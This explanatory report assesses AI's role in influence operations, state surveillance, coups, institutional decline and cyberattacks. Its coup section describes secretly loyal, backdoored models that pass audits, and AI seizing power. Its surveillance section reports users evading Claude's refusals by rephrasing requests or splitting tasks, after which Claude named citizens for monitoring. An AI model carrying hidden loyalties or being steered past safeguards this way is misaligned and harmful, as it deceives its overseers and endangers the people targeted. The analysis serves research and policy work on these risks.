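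Influence campaigns could also reach people through chatbots. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) notes that language models sometimes link to websites that belong to foreign influence operations, so a site with no readers of its own could reach people who ask a chatbot a question. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the midterms. This route will matter more if people come to rely on chatbots for news. Bode and Groome also describe research in which chatbots showed promise in rejecting conspiracy theories and gave correct answers to most questions about how to vote 92 to 95 percent of the time, though they were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

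Finally, a campaign may work even if no one believes it. *The Russian FIMI Playbook in Moldova*, by the German think tank LibMod, argues that Russia's aim there is to spread confusion and wear down trust in institutions. On this view, false stories also make other tools more effective, such as vote-buying networks, paid protests and cyberattacks, so studying disinformation alone will underestimate the whole campaign. If so, Sandu's victory is a poor test of the campaign's effect, because a government can win an election and still face a more suspicious public.

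AI could damage trust even when a particular fake fools nobody. If voters know that anyone can forge a recording, a politician caught on a genuine one can call it a forgery. The Soufan Center describes the result as a crisis of authenticity and trust. Bode and Groome report survey data in which election officials named lost trust among their main concerns about AI. These are serious judgements from people who watch the problem closely, but they don't measure whether trust has fallen.

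### Measurements that would settle it

The sceptics and their critics mostly agree that AI has increased production. Testing whether it has also increased reach would require platforms to publish how many real people saw each operation before and after its operators adopted AI. Wack and colleagues' website would be a natural place to start. Simon and Altay are right that attention is the limit if output rises tenfold and real readers by only a tenth, but wrong if readers rise nearly as fast as output. The number of real readers per staff member would also be useful, because an operation that reaches the same audience with a tenth of the staff is cheaper, so its sponsor can afford to run more operations.

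Belief is harder to measure, because even a successful campaign would hardly show in national polls. If a campaign reached 1 percent of voters and moved them by 2 points on a 100-point scale, the national average would move by 0.02 points. A survey of 1,000 people can easily be off by a point or more, so finding no change would prove very little. Researchers would need to know which people saw the content and compare them with similar people who didn't, ideally in a panel whose members had agreed to share what appeared in their feeds. They could later ask the panel members whether they voted and check the answers against public turnout records.

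A test of how AI-made fakes affect trust has to include genuine material. Suppose voters believe 80 percent of real recordings and 30 percent of fakes, and after a year of AI-made fakes they believe 70 percent of real recordings and 20 percent of fakes. The gap is still 50 points, and a study that used only fakes would report an improvement because fewer people were fooled. But because voters also believe fewer real recordings, more politicians could escape the consequences of a genuine one. Repeating the test over several years, in countries that have seen many AI fakes and countries that have seen few, would show whether the fakes caused the change.

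## Judging the risk of AI surveillance and seizures of power

Unlike an influence campaign, government surveillance doesn't need an audience, but it does need staff to follow calls, keep files and make arrests. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, and even more informants. A workforce like that is expensive, and its members can warn a suspect, leak a file, work slowly or refuse an order.

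If AI does some of this work, a ruler spends less on control and needs fewer people to cooperate. The lower cost lets a government watch more people, which mostly increases the number of harmful events. The worst events could also become more severe, because the ruler would depend less on people who might refuse the worst orders.

### What governments used Claude for

The clearest case of AI replacing skilled staff comes from Mali. Anthropic traced the design of a national surveillance platform, Lakana 360, to a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises speakers when they change SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, and infers secret meetings. A language model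 writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The consultant removed that requirement from the component that writes the dossiers, so officers can use the software without providing an order. In an older system, a phone company employee might have asked to see the order.

Anthropic also describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that has shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its dossiers covered Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, and each had a place for weaknesses that officials could exploit. If the staffing and output figures are right, AI has saved the unit an enormous amount of labour. But the figures come from Anthropic's summary of trends, and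 its detailed account of the case doesn't give the earlier number of analysts or explain the count of investigations.

The gain in Iran looks smaller. One unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. At five seconds a tweet, one person could have read them all in about 27 working days, which any security service could easily arrange. The same organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, but without a figure from before it used AI, we can't tell how much Claude contributed. A second unit, in Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. It built a browser extension that looked like a tool for prayer times but secretly collected the identities of social media users. Both units fed data into a central system in which each person's file listed their beliefs and criminal record and had a tab marked "action".

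A case from Syria shows most clearly how state power adds to what a model can do. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants against Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China, and only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives to threaten them. A private criminal with the same model would have had much less power over them.

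Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that AI has made state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Governments used AI this way without Anthropic's strongest models. Capability still mattered in Mali, however, because one person could hardly have designed a national interception system with a chatbot that wrote only short pieces of code. Once a model is good enough for that, a better one may add little, and the government's access to the phone networks matters more.

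### Facial recognition and protest in China

Anthropic's cases rarely show whether anyone went to prison as a result. The best evidence on outcomes is older and concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other public security bodies bought from makers of facial-recognition AI.

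The researchers first tested whether unrest leads to purchases of AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. That alone doesn't prove unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology.

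To deal with this, the researchers used weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. The researchers used an algorithm to choose the best predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. When they counted only the unrest that these conditions predicted, its effect on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

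They then tested whether the technology worked. Troubled places buy more AI, so comparing protests in places with more and less of it would be misleading. Instead, they looked at weather that usually brings more unrest, and found that it led to a smaller increase where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, for example from eight extra incidents to six. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

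AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools didn't reduce unrest either. This counts against the explanation that well-run places buy more technology and have fewer protests. Police departments that had bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. So the police replaced some labour with AI, as the argument about dependence on staff predicts.

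The finding on protest is less certain than the finding on purchases. In the simplest analysis, the one-quarter reduction is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require, though the result is firmer after adjusting for population. Because the purchases, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance, some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

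They also measured AI by the number of contracts, not the quality of the software. Their results therefore support the claim that a government with more AI can suppress more protest, but they aren't direct evidence of what a more capable model would add. Their protest data end in 2020, before police could have language models read millions of messages.

Political demand made the technology more plentiful and may have improved it. Within two years of a first security contract that followed unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. This affects the risk because a government's fear of protest can increase both its own motive to use AI and the capability that other governments can buy.

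### Taking power with fewer helpers

A ruler who can suppress protest still has to rely on officials and soldiers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what would happen if AI replaced those officials and soldiers. They argue that AI more capable than people at most kinds of work would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy.

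The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 500 people would stay secret less than 1 percent of the time, one that needs 50 about 60 percent of the time, and one that needs 5 about 95 percent of the time. The true figures would differ because conspirators influence one another and choose people they trust. But there have probably always been leaders who wanted to stay in power illegally and couldn't find enough helpers.

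Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could reduce the number of helpers.

An army or ministry that gradually replaces its staff with AI could end up with a workforce loyal to one leader. If the systems follow the instructions of whoever heads the organisation, with no separate duty to the law, they will carry out the leader's illegal orders, and no officer will be left to object. Most of the steps towards this need no political motive, because a ministry may want to save money and an army may want to keep up with a rival. Only the leader who gives the order has to want a coup. The danger depends strongly on capability, because as long as AI can do only half the jobs, people do the rest and can still refuse.

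A model has a secret loyalty when someone who controls its training makes it serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its users. The model could pass its tests, and a government could install it in important systems, where it would later act for that person or group. Models that help to train their successors could pass the loyalty on. Unlike with a political slant that an owner openly declares, buyers don't know what to look for.

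*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes secret loyalty from sabotage, in which an attacker merely makes a model work badly. The most sophisticated secretly loyal models would need no trigger phrase and would look for ways to help their master in many different situations. According to the paper, models may be able to do this in the near future. Auditors can question a model and watch for suspicious answers, or search its internal workings for malicious patterns. Researchers have started building test models with limited secret loyalties, and as the title of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) indicates, auditors who only question a model can miss them.

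Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems could allow the leaders of an AI company, or officials who supervise it, to seize power. They could use the systems to plan, persuade, break into computers and design weapons, gaining power until they could take control. The danger depends on their lead over everyone else. A very capable model would not give them this advantage if every court, newspaper and opposition party also had it, but a somewhat weaker one might be dangerous if only one group had it for a year.

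| Route | What AI has to be able to do | Who needs a political motive | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal workforce | Replace nearly everyone who could refuse | The leader who gives the order | Systems that must obey the law; people in key posts |
| Secret loyalty | Hide its aim in tests and act at the right time | An insider or attacker with access to training | Outside audits; models from several suppliers |
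| Exclusive access | Far outperform what others can use | A few people who control the system | Sharing it with other institutions; disclosure |

The routes also make one another easier. If only a dozen people can use a company's best model, few people could notice a secret loyalty in it. A government that then bought the model to run its police records and military logistics would bring that loyalty into its own workforce. An official with a loyal AI staff could block an inquiry into the company. This is still reasoning about systems that don't yet fully exist, and the whole chain is less likely than any single step.

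### Models that refuse

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to test that they do. This would restore the check that human officials provide, but in a different form. Some soldiers may obey an illegal order and others may not, whereas 10,000 copies of one model that receive it in the same circumstances will probably all respond in much the same way. Refusal by the models would therefore be more effective than refusal by soldiers, but obedience would also be more dangerous.

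Anthropic's surveillance cases offer some evidence on how refusal works today, and it isn't very encouraging. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer, who got further by splitting the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development.

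Claude similarly refused the Iranian surveillance units' explicit requests to profile people, but helped with many of the tools for doing so. An engineer who spent months building the same tools would probably have realised what they were for, but a model given only one part of the job at a time may fail to identify their purpose. Companies hide projects from their own staff by splitting up the work in this way, and the same method works on models.

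A ruler with an open-weight model has the easier option of removing its refusals. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards got in their way. Refusals are a better defence against a sudden coup when the army relies on a protected model, because the plotters might not have time to replace it.

In a crisis, it may also be unclear which orders are illegal. A president may claim emergency powers that parliament says do not exist, and judges may need weeks to decide. A model that obeys the president could assist a coup, but one that refuses whenever its developer has doubts gives a private company power over an elected government. This objection has already come up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Requiring several institutions to approve the model's actions would help with both problems, but it would also slow a legitimate response to an attack.

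### Rivals, force and open access

The plotters would also face other institutions. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but its members got in and voted to end martial law within hours. South Korea's Constitutional Court later said the vote happened so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The episode is evidence both for and against Davidson and colleagues' argument. Rival institutions defeated the attempt, as a sceptic would expect, but they had time to do so partly because of the half-hearted enforcement, and machines might have carried out the orders more fully.

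A coup by AI alone is implausible for now. Software can plan arrests but can't make them, and most police officers and soldiers are still human. Machines that can do their work would have to exist in large numbers first. It is easier to imagine a coup in which a few thousand armed supporters control the streets while AI runs the ministries, monitors the opposition and stops the salaries of officials who resist. In the past, mass resignations could leave a new regime unable to govern, but AI could fill those posts well before it could replace an army.

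Wide access to AI would make it harder to seize power through exclusive access. If courts, parties and journalists had models close to the best, they could search AI systems for secret loyalties or expose a plot. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues see open-weight models as a counterweight to the few leading AI companies, because a country can run and adapt such models itself. But they also note that the necessary chips come from very few suppliers, that governments tend to buy the best-supported product, and that someone still has to decide which values an adapted model should follow.

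Wide access has another drawback, since local models keep Lakana 360 running despite Anthropic's ban. Open models make it harder for an AI company to dominate a government, but they also make it easier for a government to dominate its citizens. Which danger is greater depends on the country. An open model probably adds little to the risk of dictatorship where courts can stop the police from misusing it, and much more where the security services already detain anyone they want.

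A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a leader who replaces human helpers with AI loses the people who could keep the AI under control, which makes it easy for a misaligned system to take power itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the result could be worse than an ordinary dictatorship.

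Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, but that is only slightly reassuring, because all three routes depend on AI doing things it has only recently begun to do or still can't do. The expert panel's average estimate of an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation by 2030 rests on judgement. For the next few years, it would be more informative to track the conditions the argument relies on, including how many posts in the armed forces and police a government has given to AI, whether the law binds those systems, how many people can use a company's unreleased models, and whether outsiders can audit them. If the most important posts are still held by people, better test scores alone should not make us much more worried about a coup.

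### Institutions that weaken without a coup

A country could also become less democratic without anyone plotting to seize power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that institutions answer to citizens largely because they depend on citizens for taxes, labour, military service and legitimacy. They compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and studies have often found them less accountable. If AI did much of a country's work, its government might similarly need its citizens less and the owners of AI more.

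They add that AI could weaken citizens in several ways at once. In the past, people who had no vote might still strike, and a government with a strong army might still need the support of its soldiers' families. AI could reduce people's bargaining power at work, shape the information they use to form opinions, make dissent easier to suppress and reduce the number of soldiers a state needs. People who lost influence in one area would then be less able to make up for it in another.

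The comparison with oil supports this argument less than it appears to. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship. No government yet depends on revenue from AI. One that taxed AI companies heavily might use the money to make citizens more secure and better able to organise, so how governments share the gains from AI may matter more than how capable it becomes.

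The evidence is more direct for everyday administration. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that officials in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections to answer them. The activists did this without advanced AI, which could let one person send thousands of plausible requests, each worded differently. An agency that must answer them all might ignore whole categories of requests, or add fees and complicated forms that would keep out people with little time or money.

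Automated decisions could also be harder to challenge. A court can question an official who denied someone a benefit, compare the answer with the files and punish a lie. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, it may make millions of decisions, and its owner may call the details a trade secret. Each of these difficulties is manageable on its own, but together they may leave a person with a right to appeal and no practical way to show what went wrong.

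None of this requires a hostile ruler or a disobedient model. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, an earlier version of the work, explicitly assume that models do what people intend and that AI has not replaced all human labour. They argue that widespread use is enough to cause harm, and that a political motive makes it worse because it gives someone a reason not to fix the problem. A cheap model can already overwhelm a records office, and they expect the harm to grow as models become more capable, though they don't measure how fast.

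They also consider the reply that societies will adapt, as they did to printing and the internet. They doubt there will be enough time, partly because AI may damage the institutions that have to respond. Yet one of their examples is a quick and fairly hopeful response. When fake advertisements imitating public figures spread in Taiwan in 2024, the government brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online groups, and AI combined their proposals the same day. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. But the advertisers had no allies in government, and a ruler who benefits from ignoring letters and making decisions in secret has little reason to call a citizens' assembly.

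If democracy declined slowly, no single date would mark its end, so researchers would have to look for the decline in ordinary records. They could compare agencies that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, and measure how long people wait for an answer, how often appeals succeed and how often a named official can explain a decision. If the early adopters answer faster and correct as many mistakes as before, adaptation is working. If they answer faster but almost nobody wins an appeal, the agencies may be making better decisions, or citizens may have lost the means to challenge bad ones. Independent reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of the cases by hand to find out which.

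## Weighing AI-assisted cyberattacks against defence

The targets of a cyberattack can use the same AI models as the attackers, whereas people under AI surveillance can rarely turn the technology on the police. Hackers often get in through vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let outsiders do things the makers never meant to allow. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief exploit it or help the bank remove it. Counting only the attacks or only the repairs will tend to skew an assessor's conclusion about whether new models make things worse or better.

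Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the term can refer to several outcomes, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. These can move in opposite directions. For example, if AI halves the cost of a break-in but better backups let victims recover in a day, attacks become easier but less damaging. Damage matters most for a claim about severity, but most public figures on hacking count attempts, break-ins or flaws.

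### When better tools help defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. Their model of hacking concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. Both sides search the same software, and the attacker gains a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed:

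*expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed*

Suppose a program has 10 flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides search independently.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
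| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Beyond five flaws each, the defender already knows about most of the ones the attacker finds. The attacker needs 2 units of effort to expect to find one zero day against a defender who puts in 5, but 10 units against a defender who puts in 9.

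If AI makes flaws easier for everyone to find, both sides move down the table. Better models could therefore make software easier to attack at first and safer later, even if neither side has a better model. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they thought automated tools might make this happen.

The model assumes nobody adds new flaws during the search, but AI also writes a great deal of new software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports that Lohn expects this to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a repair, called a patch, and users have to install it. If both sides find 9 of the 10 flaws but the defender fixes only 3, the attacker has 6.3 usable flaws, far more than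 in any row of the table.

Many attackers get in with a stolen password or a convincing email, without needing a software flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that rely on deception to later work. A company might eventually find nearly every flaw in a program, but it can't expect to find every occasion when an employee might be fooled.

### What attackers have gained

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the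 tactical work, mostly with freely available tools.

If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle have run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results, which were often exaggerated and sometimes made up. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 30 organisations the group could have breached without AI.

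In the Russian-aligned espionage campaign of 2026, AI mainly helped the attacker recover from being detected. Security companies normally make spying harder by learning to recognise a spy's malware, which forces the spy to write more. This operator had AI agents watch for detection and rebuild the malware until security products no longer recognised it. Anthropic thinks a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

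CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations. Anthropic's count covers targeted organisations, including some that appeared only in the operator's plans or early scouting. The confirmed thefts were still serious. The operator took email from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority, and a complete software kit for a military drone's vision system.

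*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them had Claude work on malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

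The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse rather than a random sample, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so an account can score highly without any known victim. This suits a team deciding whom to investigate, but the score does not estimate expected harm, as SaferAI's models do. The average can rise because Claude is doing more of the work, even if victims lose no more than before. The study is therefore good evidence that hackers are handing more of their work to AI, but weak evidence about how much damage they cause.

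### Whether AI has closed the gap between states and amateurs

In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. Its best example is an activist who attacked European political organisations and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Another is a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose AI agents searched network equipment for flaws and found more than a dozen possible zero days in a month. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google describes the first zero-day attack tool that it believes someone developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that.

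The banned accounts seem to support the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 different techniques and the most skilled about 20. But Anthropic gives no matching figures from before these users had AI, so the gap may always have been small by this measure. The sample may also leave out the best state hackers.

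The ability to break into computers is also only part of what makes a state dangerous. A government at war can use a stolen drone design in its own weapons or defences, while an activist could do little with it except publish it. A government can also protect its hackers from arrest and pay them for years even if they get no results. AI has probably narrowed the gap between states and other attackers much more in breaking into computers than in what they can do afterwards.

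If skill matters less, motive has more influence on who attacks, but the motive need not be political. Suppose that 1,000 people would hack for a political cause and 10,000 would do it for money, and that AI raises the share of each group able to do so from 1 to 5 percent. The number of capable political hackers rises from 10 to 50, and the number of capable criminals from 100 to 500. Both groups grow fivefold, so political hackers make up the same share of capable attackers as before.

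Among Anthropic's cases, the attacks with the most victims were for profit. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to release it, broke into one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Another breach of a software supplier exposed thousands of organisations. These cases also best fit the strict meaning of severity, because a single break-in harmed so many victims. The criminals chose suppliers because the attacks were lucrative, but a political attacker could also target suppliers to reach many organisations at once.

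A political motive changes when attackers give up and what they do with the data they steal. Criminals have little reason to keep attacking a company once it costs more than they expect to earn, so a defender can often stop them by being a less attractive target than others. A spy who wants one ministry's email can't switch to another target, and a government may keep funding the attack long after a criminal would have stopped. Stolen records of people's political opinions might earn a criminal very little, but leaking them could get those people fired or put them in danger.

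### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software makers and researchers record most publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, where each flaw has its own CVE number. The total for 2026 passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of the growth comes from more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers, which Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, gives as a reason not to divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded.

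VulnCheck finds that attackers have used about 1.4 percent of the flaws recorded in 2026, and that this percentage has been stable. At that rate, attackers would use 700 flaws out of 50,000, but 1,400 out of 100,000. A hospital's security staff have to deal with the number of dangerous flaws, so their work gets harder as the total grows, even if the percentage stays the same.

The number of exploited flaws has not quite doubled, because a larger share of flaws was exploited in 2025. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the share as 1.9 percent for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its catalogue in 2025. Cornelißen reports a count of 1,363 for 2026 by mid-November, about 54 percent more with several weeks of the year left. Google's narrower count reached 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025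 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100 percent.

Some signs suggest that defenders are finding more flaws before attackers do. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), found that attackers had used 28.9 percent of 2025's exploited flaws on or before the day they were published. That share fell to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with help from AI, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. Garrity judged the effect of AI so far to be "real but modest".

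That judgement may already be out of date. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. If its November figure counts the same thing, another 868 followed in about four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. VulnCheck also sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it has a commercial reason to tell customers that the overall total matters less.

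Attackers are also exploiting published flaws sooner. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think that hackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to look for zero days. In February 2026, for example, a flaw that an AI research agent had found in software from the company BeyondTrust became public. One group was exploiting it within four days, and five more were doing so by the end of the week. Defenders found this flaw first, which helps the defence in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but attackers exploited it before some customers had protected themselves.

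Large software companies have responded by releasing far more patches. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, objects that such totals mislead because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. A company could fix 1,000 harmless flaws and leave the one attackers want. Even so, Microsoft's record shows that a rich company can now repair its own products faster than was possible a few years ago.

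People with less time and money maintain much of the world's software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws and reports them to the software's maintainers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck reviewed the project's public record and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers. On those figures, only about 4 percent had a fix. VulnCheck has also found discrepancies in Anthropic's published data, so the true backlog may be different.

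A flaw that only Anthropic and a maintainer know about is less dangerous than one announced publicly. But attackers may find it too if they get models that search in similar ways, and open-weight models catch up with the leading models in hacking ability within months. Because of the number of reports they receive, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have taken reports of all but the most serious flaws in public since October 2026. They hope that more people will help to assess and fix the flaws. Public reporting may clear the backlog sooner, but it also lets attackers read about the flaws before there is a patch.

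### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Because the AI tool was only one part of the operation, the $6.3 billion total does not show how much AI adds to crime.

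The security executive Ori Segal disagrees. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Segal argues that Binance's hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps did not require AI. On this view, the attack differed from earlier thefts because the victim was using AI, and the attackers didn't need a capable model of their own.

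Both accounts could be true, but we still wouldn't know how much would have been stolen without AI. That depends on which systems the tool could access. If an employee's password would have opened the same systems, the thieves might have taken the same sum by using one. If the tool had wider access than any one employee, Binance's decision to use it may have made the theft much larger. The attackers may also have used AI to prepare the interviews, in which case it saved them work but wasn't necessary. The size of the loss doesn't show how much difference AI made, because it depends heavily on how much money Binance held.

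Even so, Segal identifies a risk that studies of attackers' models would miss. Organisations often give AI tools access to private data and important systems, and Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. More capable AI could increase this risk even if it didn't help hackers, because companies will trust a more capable tool with more of their work.

If the FBI is right, a government committed the theft for money, which it could spend on political ends. A count of attacks by motive could therefore list the theft as either political or financial.

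### The attackers and targets that fit best

The claim fits attackers who already had a motive and plenty of time but lacked skilled help, such as the activist and the smaller criminal groups. It fits powerful states less well, since they could already break into most of the places they cared about. It does fit a state campaign against many small targets, such as all of an enemy's drone-parts suppliers, because that might once have taken more hackers than even a large intelligence agency could spare.

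The most vulnerable targets are organisations that hold valuable information and are slow to repair their systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls these trailing-edge organisations. Political parties, campaign groups and small news outlets often fall into this group because they depend on volunteers, cheap websites and outside suppliers. They also hold information that political attackers want, and a leak just before a vote can do damage that later repairs cannot undo. A software supplier with thousands of customers is a different kind of weak point because one mistake there can expose them all.

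Power companies and hospitals have money for defence but can't always use it quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, so the tools are hard to adopt where reliability is essential, while attackers can use whatever works. This argument applies least to companies that search their own code with the best models and can update their customers' machines automatically.

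Time to repair is therefore a better guide to the danger than the latest model's score on a hacking test. In June 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. An agency that meets this deadline closes most published flaws before many attackers have learned to use them, though it is still vulnerable to zero days and stolen passwords. Half of the exploited flaws were in use within 80 days, and a local council that takes six months to fix a flaw gives attackers longer than that.

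## Judging the risk from weapons and military use

A hacker can do most of the work on a computer, but an attack with a weapon also takes materials, equipment and people who can handle them. How much AI helps an attacker depends on which of these the attacker lacks. Violent groups and lone attackers have a motive but usually can't kill on a large scale, so a more capable model could change the danger they pose. Armies already have that ability, so the risk from their use of AI depends on whether it weakens their restraint, speeds up their decisions or leads them into mistakes.

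*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) observes that very few people have both the means and the motive to carry out a catastrophic attack, and that AI could change this. The worry is that violent groups with the motive could gain the means.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers test this with uplift trials. They randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task, either writing a plan that nobody carries out or doing a safe stand-in for dangerous laboratory work. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use AI. Both have internet access because much of the relevant science is public, and a model that only repeats a textbook adds little.

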